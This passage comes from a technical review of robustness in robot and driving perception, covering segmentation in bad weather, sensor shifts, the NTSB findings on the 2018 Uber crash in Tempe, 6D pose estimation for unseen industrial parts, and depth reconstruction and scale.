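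Li and colleagues' addition is meant to reduce confusion between large regions such as road, pavement and sky. They divide each picture into 64 patches and find those where the teacher's predictions are split between two classes. They then paste in pixels from patches of the same class in the same picture where the teacher's confidence is higher. The student is trained to make the same prediction before and after the swap, which should lead it to put clean and snowy pavement in the same class. In a smaller version of the system, this raised mIoU from 62.6 to 64.5. Swapping pixels between different classes lowered it to 60.5, even with the labels changed to match. But the method takes the class of each bad-weather patch from the pseudo-labels, so it cannot help much where those are badly wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it is less effective on very dark nights.

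Self-training has improved a lot since 2021, when Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on ACDC. Some used pseudo-labels, and others tried to make the two sets of pictures look alike to the network. Six of the eight did worse than the same network without adaptation, which scored 38.0. The best scored 45.7, slightly below the 47.1 of a network trained on 100 labelled ACDC pictures. Labelling those 100 pictures would take about 330 hours. According to Li and colleagues, later methods raised the score to 55.4, then 68.0, then 70.4, and their own method reached 75.7.

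Much of that rise came from better networks. MIC, one of the earlier methods, had scored 70.4 with an older backbone, the part of a network that turns a picture into features. Li and colleagues replaced that backbone with a newer one, DINOv3, and their own addition then contributed only 1.3 to 2.0 points. *FRIEREN* measures the effect of self-training more directly, because it compares the same model before and after. The model's score on ACDC rose from 61.85 to 66.08, recovering about a fifth of the points it had lost when moved from clear weather.

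The model with the highest average score is not always the best one for a car. Li and colleagues' method beat the earlier WA2Net by 77.2 to 72.8 on people and by 60.4 to 50.2 on riders. It did worse on road, at 90.2 against 94.5, and much worse on sky, at 77.4 against 95.6. Mistaking sky for a building may not matter much for driving, but a car that fails to recognise road can brake for no reason.

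### When self-training stops helping

Englert and colleagues asked whether self-training is still worthwhile when engineers start with a strong backbone and varied labelled data. They tested on Cityscapes, so their results apply more to new places than to bad weather. The table gives mIoU with and without self-training on unlabelled Cityscapes images.

| Labelled training data | Without self-training | With self-training | Change |
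|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real datasets, including ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adding more unlabelled pictures made little difference, but self-training protected against a poor choice of labelled data. When the researchers replaced one of the three synthetic datasets with another, the score fell from 79.7 to 75.9 without self-training, but only from 81.5 to 80.8 with it.

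Adding a few local labels helped more. Englert and colleagues trained on three synthetic datasets, then on 186 labelled Cityscapes pictures together with the unlabelled ones, and reached 85.1, the same score as with all 2,975 labelled training pictures. At an hour and a half per picture, labelling 186 takes about 280 hours, while labelling the full set takes nearly 4,500. They conclude that self-training is a fallback for places where the gap is large and nobody can supply labels. Heavy snow or fog may well be such a case, since a team has to wait for the weather before it can collect any pictures.

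### Keeping the backbone frozen

Domain generalisation uses no pictures from the new conditions, labelled or unlabelled. The most successful recent approach starts with a backbone already trained on a huge, varied collection of pictures and changes as little of it as possible. The DINO models are popular for this. They are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled pictures, largely by being trained to produce matching features for different views of the same picture.

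Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the backbone's weights to suit a few thousand images of streets on clear days. The backbone may then lose features useful in fog, much as OWLv2 lost the ability to identify objects by name after training on tabletop scenes. Freezing the backbone prevents this and need not reduce accuracy on familiar images. In *DINOv3* (2025), a decoder trained on a completely frozen backbone matched the best earlier result on ADE20k, a standard segmentation benchmark, with 63.0 mIoU.

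*Rein++* (2025) describes a way to steer a frozen backbone without changing it. The backbone consists of a stack of layers, each of which passes on a list of features for every small patch of the picture. Between the layers, Rein++ inserts a small trained module that adds a correction:

input to the next layer = features + correction.

The module calculates the correction by comparing each patch with a set of learned lists of numbers called tokens. Different tokens can come to represent different kinds of object, so a patch showing a car can get a different correction from a patch showing the road. One token is a dummy, and a patch that matches it gets little correction from the others, so features that are already good are left alone. Training adjusts only these modules and the final segmentation stage.

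With the largest DINOv2 backbone, this method beat fine-tuning the whole network by 6.4, 3.9 and 2.4 points in three sets of tests on unfamiliar streets. Training it with a somewhat smaller backbone takes less than 12 hours on one consumer graphics card.

*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (October 2026) combines frozen versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. It assumes that fog, darkness and changes of style mostly affect the part of the features that varies slowly across the picture, while edges and fine structure vary quickly. The method therefore subtracts the slow part's mean from all the features and divides the result by the slow part's spread. If fog shifts the features of a whole street in the same direction, this removes most of the shift but keeps the outline of a parked car.

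The table shows its ACDC scores alongside those of older models. The HRNet scores come from Sakaridis and colleagues, who may have used different test images, so small differences between HRNet and the other models mean little.

| Model | ACDC labels used | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021) | None | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RobustNet (2021) | None | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
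| HGFormer (2023) | None | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| Rein (2024), the forerunner of Rein++ | None | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| Frozen CLIP and DINOv2 (2026) | None | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet (2021) | 1,600 pictures | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

The 2026 model was trained without any labelled images of fog, yet it did better in fog than the HRNet trained on ACDC. Its results at night are still much worse. Compared with HGFormer, which does not use a large pre-trained backbone of this kind, the new model scored about 14 points higher in fog but only five points higher at night. Fog reduces contrast but leaves most outlines visible, whereas darkness can remove them entirely, and no processing of the features can then restore them.

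The choice of backbone again matters more than the method built around it. On two other street datasets, the frozen pair of backbones averaged 70.9 before the researchers added their new modules and 73.0 afterwards. The best older model in the comparison, built on ResNet, averaged 56.4. It is hard to say how unfamiliar bad weather is to these backbones. Li and colleagues note that the pre-training collections contain far fewer pictures of bad weather than of good, but they still contain some.

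Engineers can combine self-training with a frozen backbone. Li and colleagues froze only the first two stages of DINOv3 during self-training. One version of *Rein++* freezes the whole backbone, adds a teacher and student, and uses outlines from the Segment Anything Model to sharpen the pseudo-labels.

### Changing the sensor, its position or the whole robot

Weather changes the scene in front of a car, but the car's own equipment can also change, such as when a camera fails or a manufacturer moves the laser scanner on a new model. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition that drew 143 teams, in which three of the five tracks dealt with changes of this kind. The scores measure how much teams improved on a baseline, but not how much the changes had reduced accuracy.

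| Track | Score | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about corrupted driving pictures | Weighted average, % | 43.5 | 61.0 |
| Detecting objects with the laser scanner in a new position | mAP, 0 to 1 | 0.605 | 0.784 |
| Moving a detector from cars to drones and four-legged robots | mAP, % | 45.07 | 58.54 |

In the first track, vision-language models answered questions about pictures from several cameras, degraded by effects such as blur or bad weather. The questions covered what was there, what would happen next and what the car should do. The winning team used a larger model to write extra training answers and then fine-tuned a smaller one on corrupted pictures. On open questions about objects in the final round, the team scored 57.7 and the baseline 21.7, but on multiple-choice questions about what the cameras showed, the team scored 53.1 and the baseline 78.6.

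The second track required detectors to work, without retraining, with scanner positions that were not in their training data. Moving a scanner changes which surfaces its laser reaches and how densely the points fall on them. The winner raised mAP by about 30%, but its average error in an object's speed was 2.57 metres per second, worse than the baseline's 2.25. The runner-up's mAP was almost as high, at 0.765, and its speed error was only 0.58. A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second, so the winning detector could not reliably distinguish somebody standing still from somebody stepping into the road.

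Teams in the third track had labelled laser scans from cars and unlabelled ones from the other robots. A four-legged robot scans from knee height and sways as it walks, while a drone scans from above. The baseline already used self-training, and leading teams improved it by selecting pseudo-labels more strictly and altering the training data to resemble the new robot's scans. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Kong and colleagues list 45.07 as the baseline's overall score but elsewhere give the same figure for cars seen from the drone. The winner found more cars than the baseline when a loose fit was enough, but both scored 25.4 at a stricter overlap threshold (an IoU of 0.7), so better adaptation had helped the robot detect cars but not locate them more precisely.

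### Tempe: 5.6 seconds without a correct prediction

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs from the car's records what the system had computed at each moment.

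The car's radar detected Herzberg in the dark 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. In the camera recordings she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar, the laser scanner, do not need daylight.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
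| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Nowhere after each switch, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

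The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on the object's class. For instance, the system normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Movement can't be calculated from a single position, so the system treated Herzberg as stationary. Once the class had stayed the same for a moment, the software had some history again, but it also assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane, when she was walking across it.

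Classifying Herzberg correctly might not have been enough either. The system assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and she was crossing where there was none. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that somebody would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed speed and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

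### Which faults were failures of perception

The unstable classification was a failure of perception. A person walking beside a bicycle has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, which may have contributed, but this hardly explains the label "vehicle". The sensors worked, however, and detected an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds. Software that kept the history of positions could have detected that the object was moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it was classified. Discarding that history was a design decision, and so was not assigning a predicted goal to people away from crosswalks.

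Uber also limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room to stop.

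The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the car was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no warning. By the time the second had passed, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

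Even this late, stronger braking could have helped a great deal. The police estimated that the car could slow by an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 left when it detected the danger. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at well below 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

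The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look back at the road for five seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators too little and not doing enough about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

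After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a case its engineers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases.

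### Investigations and fleet records since Tempe

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise. The investigation followed four crashes in poor visibility, from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly.

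Other cases look more like the design faults in Tempe. In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software after a car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The software had underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would do. In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. In one incident that helped prompt a federal investigation, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, so it had probably detected the bus but chosen the wrong action.

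Investigations of failures cannot show how common those failures are. Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison is not independent, and it covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare. It is good evidence that a driverless fleet can be safer than human drivers on familiar streets, but little evidence of how safe it would be on a snowy night in a city where it has never driven.

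## Object pose: from trained objects to unseen parts

A robot arm plugging in a connector has only a few millimetres to spare, so it needs an accurate estimate of the connector's 6D pose (its 3D position and orientation). For years, pose estimators had to be trained on labelled pictures of every object the robot would handle. Factories change their parts often, so researchers have turned to estimators that work on parts that weren't in the training data. These estimators need either a CAD model (a digital 3D model) of the new part or some reference pictures of it.

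### Measuring a pose instead of drawing it

People can draw a box or an outline around an object in a picture, but they cannot judge the object's pose well from the picture. An annotator can move a 3D model over the picture until its outline matches the object's, but moving the model a centimetre further from the camera hardly changes its outline. Dataset builders therefore usually measure poses with equipment.

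*CHIP* (2025), a dataset of wooden chairs in industrial settings, had a robot arm hold each chair and calculated the chair's pose from the arm's movements. *MR6D* filmed some of its scenes in a hall with 55 motion-capture cameras, which tracked the moving camera. Annotators only had to line up the 3D models once per scene, which took under a minute, and software worked out the poses for every frame. For scenes with moving objects, *MR6D* put markers on the objects and changed the markers' positions several times so that a model could not learn to read the pose from them.

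For *IndustryShapes*, Sapoutzoglou, Vaggelis and colleagues (2026) filmed five tools and components from a car-assembly setting. They used printed markers to label the poses where they could. Elsewhere they marked points in the video that matched known points on the CAD model, and software tracked those points from frame to frame and solved for the pose. To check the labels, they compared the depth measured by the camera with the depth implied by each labelled pose. The two differed by 9 to 10 millimetres on average. Some of that is the depth camera's error, but labels like these cannot show whether an estimator is accurate to a millimetre.

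### Exact labels from a CAD model

Rendering avoids the measurement problem, since the exact pose of every object drawn is already an input to the software. One CAD model can produce any number of labelled pictures.

Synthetic pictures still differ from real ones, so engineers use two methods, often together. Photorealistic rendering reduces the difference by simulating how light bounces off materials. Domain randomisation varies the lighting, textures, backgrounds and camera positions far more than necessary, so that the network cannot rely on any of them and a real picture looks like one more variation.

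Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, compared these choices on T-LESS, a dataset of 30 industrial objects without surface texture. They trained detectors on photorealistic renderings and tested them on 900 real pictures. The detectors predicted only bounding boxes, so the results show how well training on renderings transfers to real pictures, not how accurate a pose would be. The scores are mAP averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

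| Training pictures | Small detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rendered | 0.152 | – |
| 50,000 rendered | 0.129 | – |
| 50,000 rendered, with randomisation | 0.404 | 0.608 |
| The same, then 50 real pictures | 0.627 | 0.742 |

Ten times as many renderings did not help. Tao and Choi argue that extra pictures are of little use if they repeat the same assumptions about light and materials. Randomisation tripled the small detector's score, and 50 real pictures containing 300 labelled objects added another 22 points. So rendering removes most of the labelling work, but a small set of real labels is still worth having.

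Part of the remaining gap comes from the CAD model, which may leave out wear, surface finish and small differences between copies of the same part. The renderer adds errors because it only approximates reflections, camera noise and the faults of depth sensors.

Rendered labels can also be too accurate for training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WAPR*, trained a pose estimator entirely on renderings. They made about 50,000 variants of 944 scanned household objects by changing their shape and surface, then rendered two million pictures. The estimator takes an object mask as one of its inputs. It averaged 0.768 on three test datasets when trained with the renderer's perfect masks, and 0.818 when trained with imperfect masks from a segmentation model, because those resemble the masks it receives in use.

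### Estimating the pose of a part it has never seen

WAPR follows the same general plan as FoundationPose, the 2024 estimator from the grasping tests described earlier. Given a colour image, a depth image and a CAD model, its fast version works like this:

1. Segment the object. A general-purpose segmentation model proposes regions of the image, and a matching program keeps those whose features resemble pictures rendered from the CAD model.
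2. Make some rough guesses. The depth values inside the mask give an approximate position. For the orientation, WAPR tries 12 candidates, made from four evenly spaced viewing directions with three rotations of the picture for each.
3. Refine the guesses. WAPR renders the CAD model in each candidate pose, with rotation R and translation t. A network compares the rendering with the real image and outputs a correction, ΔR for the rotation and Δt for the translation. The new pose is ΔR·R and t + Δt. WAPR renders the object again in that pose and repeats the comparison. All 12 candidates get two rounds, and the best four get three more.
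4. Rank the results. A scoring network borrowed from FoundationPose rates the refined candidates, and WAPR returns the one with the highest score.

Fewer candidates mean less rendering, but they leave bigger errors for the refiner to correct. The three rotations in step 2 are 120 degrees apart, so even the nearest candidate can be 60 degrees off. According to Wang and colleagues, FoundationPose's refiner corrects at most 22.5 degrees. They trained WAPR's refiner on errors of up to 90 degrees. When both methods started from 12 candidates on two datasets, FoundationPose averaged 0.741 and WAPR 0.824. Training on errors of up to 180 degrees made WAPR worse, since the rendered and real pictures then often show opposite sides of the object and have little in common.

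Symmetrical objects also cause difficulty because they have more than one correct rotation. A plain hexagonal nut has six, since it looks the same after each 60-degree turn. If the training labels used one of the six arbitrarily, the network would be trained to give different answers for pictures that look identical. Annotators therefore recorded the type of symmetry of each of the 944 scans, and software used this to choose one consistent answer. Without that step, WAPR's average fell from 0.818 to 0.801.

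### The BOP Challenge, from trained to unseen objects

The main public record of progress is the BOP Challenge (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation), the competition that Nguyen and colleagues report on. Its early editions tested methods on the same objects they had trained on. According to R6D's *9th International Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2024), accuracy with CAD models had risen by more than 50% since 2019. The 2023 edition also tested methods on unseen objects, whose CAD models they received only when the test began.

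In 2024 the organisers added tasks with no CAD model, in which a method must learn the object from a reference video, and a detection task that does not specify which objects are in the picture. BOP (2025) describes the next edition, which had separate tracks for industrial parts, seen from one viewpoint or several. R6D (2026) presents the 2026 benchmark, BOP-Refer, which moves towards language by requiring a model to locate things from descriptions such as "the object carried by the person".

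BOP's main score for localising known objects in a picture is average recall (AR), the mean of three recall scores with different measures of error. One compares the visible surfaces in the estimated and true poses, and another takes the largest error in the flat image, in pixels. The third matters most for grasping. It is the largest distance between matching points on the object's surface:

error = min over S of max over x of ‖(R′x + t′) − (RSx + t)‖.

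Here x is a point on the object, R′ and t′ are the estimated pose, R and t are the true pose, and S runs over the rotations that leave the object looking the same. On BOP's classic datasets, the tolerances for this distance range from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter, in steps of 5%.

The table shows results for unseen objects with CAD models, averaged over seven classic datasets. Wang and colleagues compiled the figures, and the year is when each method was published.

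| Method | Year | AR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaPose | 2022 | 0.628 | 142 |
| GenFlow | 2024 | 0.686 | 11.1 |
| SAM-6D | 2024 | 0.704 | 4.4 |
| FoundationPose | 2024 | 0.734 | 29.3 |
| Co-op | 2025 | 0.771 | 6.9 |
| Co-op, fast version | 2025 | 0.759 | 0.77 |
| FreeZeV2 | 2025 | 0.833 | 21.7 |
| WAPR | 2026 | 0.845 | 50.8 |
| WAPR, fast version | 2026 | 0.806 | 0.72 |

The fast version of WAPR scores 18 points higher than MegaPose and takes about a two-hundredth of the time, although newer graphics cards account for some of the speedup. Better segmentation explains only a little of the gain in accuracy, since WAPR still scored 0.824 when it used the same detector as MegaPose.

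Detecting an unseen object is harder than estimating its pose afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues report that in 2024 the accuracy of 2D detection for unseen objects was still 53% behind that for seen ones. Methods trained on each object are also still faster. On BOP's leaderboard for seen objects, PoseDETR, a method from January 2026, scores 0.596 from a colour image alone in 0.012 seconds. Such a method may well suit a production line that makes the same few parts for years.

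### What three degrees does to a long part

Suppose a robot has to pick up a straight bar 250 millimetres long and 20 millimetres thick. The estimator gets the position of one end exactly right but the bar's direction wrong by 3 degrees, and the robot reaches for the other end. The error there is

250 × sin 3° ≈ 13 millimetres.

A gripper that opens to 30 millimetres has 5 millimetres of clearance on each side of the bar. If it is off by more than that, one finger will come down on the bar. The angle must be accurate to about 1.1 degrees to keep the gripper within 5 millimetres.

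This estimate would score 90% on BOP's surface-distance measure and still lead to a collision. Its error of 13 millimetres is 5.2% of the bar's length, so it fails the strictest of the ten tolerances and passes the other nine. The robot could avoid the collision by gripping the bar near the end whose position is known, but that would not help if it then had to push the far end into a hole.

In *OV-PEAR*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how much error in the starting pose a real task, plugging in a USB connector, could tolerate. They deliberately added errors and let a compliant controller, which gives way slightly on contact, try to correct them.

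| Position error | Angular error | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 mm | Up to 1° | 100% |
| 3–5 mm | Up to 1° | 98% |
| 3–5 mm | 1–3° | 73% |
| Over 5 mm | Any | 0% |
| Any | Over 3° | 0% |

Success drops sharply once the pose error exceeds the controller's range, so how often the robot succeeds depends on the share of estimates within that range, and the average pose error is a poor predictor. SAM-6D, which scores 0.704 on BOP's classic datasets, produced a usable pose in only three of 50 trials with the USB connector. Most of the other estimates had the wrong orientation or put the connector's centre too far away.

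### Shiny, plain and thin parts

Scores also fall on industrial parts. The parts in BOP's three industrial datasets are reflective, lack texture or lie in dense piles. In tests by Tang and colleagues on these datasets, FoundationPose averaged 0.495, SAM-6D 0.529 and FRTPose-WAPR, a pipeline for industrial parts, 0.562.

Sapoutzoglou and colleagues filmed tools and components on holders, in boxes and on trolleys, not just parts piled in bins. They tested three methods trained on these objects and two that were not. FoundationPose, which was not trained on them, did best on the factory scenes with an AR of 0.67. EPOS and ZebraPose, which were trained on them, scored 0.51 and 0.50.

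Training on the right object may still help, despite this result. Most of the training pictures showed one object by itself, while the test scenes were cluttered, and the trained methods did better on objects whose training scenes had been more cluttered. FoundationPose's varied training may have prepared it for this distribution shift. FoundationPose also uses depth, which EPOS and ZebraPose do not.

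The type of part made as much difference as the choice of method. In the factory scenes, FoundationPose scored 0.78 on the easiest object and 0.31 on a thin, reflective one. ZebraPose scored 0.84 and 0.11 on the same two objects, even though it had been trained on both. A part without texture gives a network few details to match, and reflections are unreliable for matching because they move across the surface as the camera moves. Depth sensors also have trouble with shiny surfaces, which the next section covers.

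Segmentation was weak too. CNOS, which matches image regions to a CAD model, had a mask mAP of 0.203 in the factory scenes and 0.512 in an office with the same five objects. A method that relies on those masks would often start from the wrong pixels.

### Pallets seen from a distance

*MR6D* instead tests large objects that mobile robots see from further away and from unusual angles. Its 16 objects, which include a pallet, storage bins and a suitcase, are too big for an ordinary gripper. Segmentation errors nearly halved FoundationPose's score here, but even with true masks it scored less than half of what it scores on the classic BOP datasets.

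Distance and poor depth data explain part of the shortfall. The lowest score with true masks, 0.293, came from a camera mounted 40 centimetres above the floor on a transport robot. Some of its scenes were in direct sunlight, which left the depth images almost empty, and FoundationPose needs depth for its first estimate of the position. Large objects also block the camera's view of much of their own surface. When the camera saw mainly one flat face of a bin, with a similar bin beside it, the estimated orientation could be completely wrong. FoundationPose sometimes returned the pose of a nearby object when the target was partly hidden. It could also get one or both poses wrong when two similar objects were stacked closely together.

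The segmentation errors arose because Segment Anything tends to split a large object into pieces. A pose estimator that receives only one panel of a bin will try to fit the whole bin to that panel.

These scores may make mobile robots look worse than they are. A robot four metres from a pallet only needs a rough pose to start driving towards it, and it can estimate the pose again when it is closer. MR6D therefore suggests giving less weight to errors on distant objects. Its labels are also accurate only to within a few centimetres, which is enough for driving up to a pallet but not for judging a precise grasp.

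### Doing without the CAD model

Many workshops have no CAD model of the part in front of the robot. Methods that work without one build a description of the object from reference images, a step called onboarding. They have usually been much less accurate than methods that use CAD models. In the factory scenes of Sapoutzoglou and colleagues, FoundationPose scored 0.67 with CAD models and 0.25 without them.

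*NovaSplat* (Floros, Sartinas and colleagues, 2026) narrowed that gap. The method starts with a video of about 400 frames, such as a person could record by walking around the object with a phone. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, then represents the object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It can render the blobs from any angle, so they replace a CAD model. Onboarding takes 7.8 minutes per object and requires no manual pose labels.

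To find the object later, NovaSplat matches features of the new colour and depth image with its renderings, which gives a rough pose. It then adjusts the pose to reduce a weighted sum of two errors: the difference in appearance between the rendered and real images, and the distance between their 3D points. On validation images, this adjustment raised the score from 0.724 to 0.736. A standard method that aligns only the 3D points lowered the score from 0.724 to 0.471, because a shape recovered from video is too rough to align precisely.

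On HOPEv2, a dataset of toy groceries in cluttered rooms, NovaSplat had an average precision of 0.529. The best earlier method without CAD models scored 0.452, and the best method in the comparison that used CAD models, a version of Co-op, scored 0.514. The comparison does not include FreeZeV2 or WAPR, which beat Co-op on the classic datasets, so CAD models may still be an advantage even for groceries. NovaSplat is slow, at 56 seconds per image, but a lighter version takes 18 seconds and scores 0.528.

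On the parts in IndustryShapes, CAD models remained far ahead:

| Method | CAD model | Factory scenes, AR | Office scenes, AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationPose | Yes | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| NovaSplat | No | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| FoundationPose | No | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Black, shiny surfaces make a part hard to reconstruct as well as hard to recognise. When Floros and colleagues recovered the camera positions from video alone, the median error was 1.1 millimetres for a textured grocery item and 9.5 millimetres for the shiniest, plainest part. More footage is unlikely to fix this, since using only a quarter of the frames barely changed accuracy on the groceries.

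OV-PEAR instead uses a generative model to predict the whole 3D shape of a part from one picture, including the side hidden from the camera. The robot then finds the scale that best fits its depth measurements, views the part from other angles, and deletes pieces of the predicted shape where the camera shows empty space. In the real workbench tests, building a model from four views took about 33 seconds, and each later pose estimate took about half a second.

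OV-PEAR averaged 0.657 on BOP's industrial datasets, where it had only one view, ahead of the three other methods tested. With four views of household items on a cluttered workbench, its average position error was 1.3 centimetres, compared with 12.6 for FoundationPose. Its average angular error was still 13 degrees, which would misplace the far end of the 250-millimetre bar by 57 millimetres.

It did much better on connectors. It got the USB connector's pose within tolerance in 42 of 50 trials when it built a new model each time, and in all 20 trials when it used a model it had already checked. Complete assemblies were less reliable. The robot grasped 299 of 300 connectors, but plugged in 86 of 100 USB connectors, 95 of 100 network connectors and 71 of 100 multi-pin industrial ones. The vision system had usually located the connector well enough by then, and most failures came from connectors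 that shifted in the gripper, small errors in the angle of the socket, or pins that jammed.

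## Depth and 3D reconstruction: glass, mirrors and unfamiliar scenes

Most of the pose estimators in the last section start from a depth image, and a robot also needs depth to avoid collisions. The robot can get depth from a sensor that sends out light, from several pictures, or from a trained network. All three depend on assumptions about how light reaches the camera, and these assumptions fail for glass and mirrors.

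### Sensors, matching and networks

An active depth sensor sends out light and measures what comes back. Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras time the round trip. If light returns after 13.3 nanoseconds, it has travelled 4 metres, so the surface is 2 metres away. Structured-light sensors project a pattern and calculate depth from how the pattern shifts on each surface. These sensors need no training examples, but they rely on light bouncing back from the first surface it reaches.

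Matching compares pictures from different positions. Nearby points shift more between two pictures than distant ones do. For two cameras side by side,

distance = focal length × distance between cameras / shift.

With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a point that shifts by 30 pixels between the two images is 600 × 0.1 / 30 = 2 metres away. Programs such as COLMAP extend this to many pictures and also work out the camera positions. Neither method needs labels, but these programs assume that each point stays still and looks the same from every position. They also find few points to match on a blank wall.

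A network can predict depth from a single picture, using cues such as perspective and the usual sizes of objects. Early networks did poorly outside the settings they had trained on, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), and the latest networks learn from tens of millions of images.

Other networks reconstruct a whole scene from several pictures. DUSt3R (2024) takes two pictures and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in one shared coordinate system. With more pictures, it works pair by pair, and a separate optimisation step aligns the results (*SpatialBench*, 2026). VGGT (2025) handles hundreds of pictures in one pass and also predicts where each camera was. Depth Anything 3 accepts any number of views. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) presents a successor to VGGT with up to 10 billion parameters.

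These networks can sometimes succeed where matching fails. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) describes tests with identical objects arranged in a circle. Matching programs had trouble telling the objects apart, but VGGT did better when uneven lighting made them look different. When the lighting was symmetrical too, every method failed, because the pictures did not contain enough information to tell the objects apart.

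### Labels from software

Few of the labels for these networks come from people. VGGT-Ω learned from about 4 million labelled image sequences, of which about 3 million came from existing datasets, including simulations and recordings from real devices.

Wang and colleagues made the rest from 40 million unlabelled videos. A vision-language model rejected 90% of them as unsuitable. A detector marked people, cars and other things that might move, so that later steps could ignore them. Matching programs and COLMAP then calculated camera positions and depth, and the pipeline kept a depth value only if other views agreed with it. This left about 800,000 sequences. The researchers labelled only 1,000 sequences by hand, to train a filter that removes poor reconstructions.

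Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2 million sequences reduced the average error in 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073. At that rate, halving the error takes nearly 40 times the data, compared with about ten times for the ImageNet classifiers described earlier. But here the extra labels mostly require computing time.

### Why pictures do not fix the scale

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 10-centimetre mug one metre away is 600 × 0.1 / 1 = 60 pixels tall in the picture. A 20-centimetre copy of the mug two metres away is also 60 pixels tall. Adding a second picture from another position doesn't make it possible to tell the two mugs apart, because doubling the size of the whole room and the distance between the camera positions produces the same two pictures. Many networks, including *VG3R* (2026), therefore recover depth only up to an unknown scale. They might put the mug 2 units away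 and a laptop 3 units away without giving the length of a unit.

One known distance is enough to find the scale of the reconstruction. Suppose the robot moves its camera 10 centimetres, measured from its joints, and the network estimates the same movement as 0.2 units. One unit is then 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 metres, so the mug, at 2 units, is 1 metre away, and the laptop, at 3 units, is 1.5 metres away. If the measured movement is 1 centimetre too long, every distance comes out 10% too long, and the robot reaches 10 centimetres past the mug.

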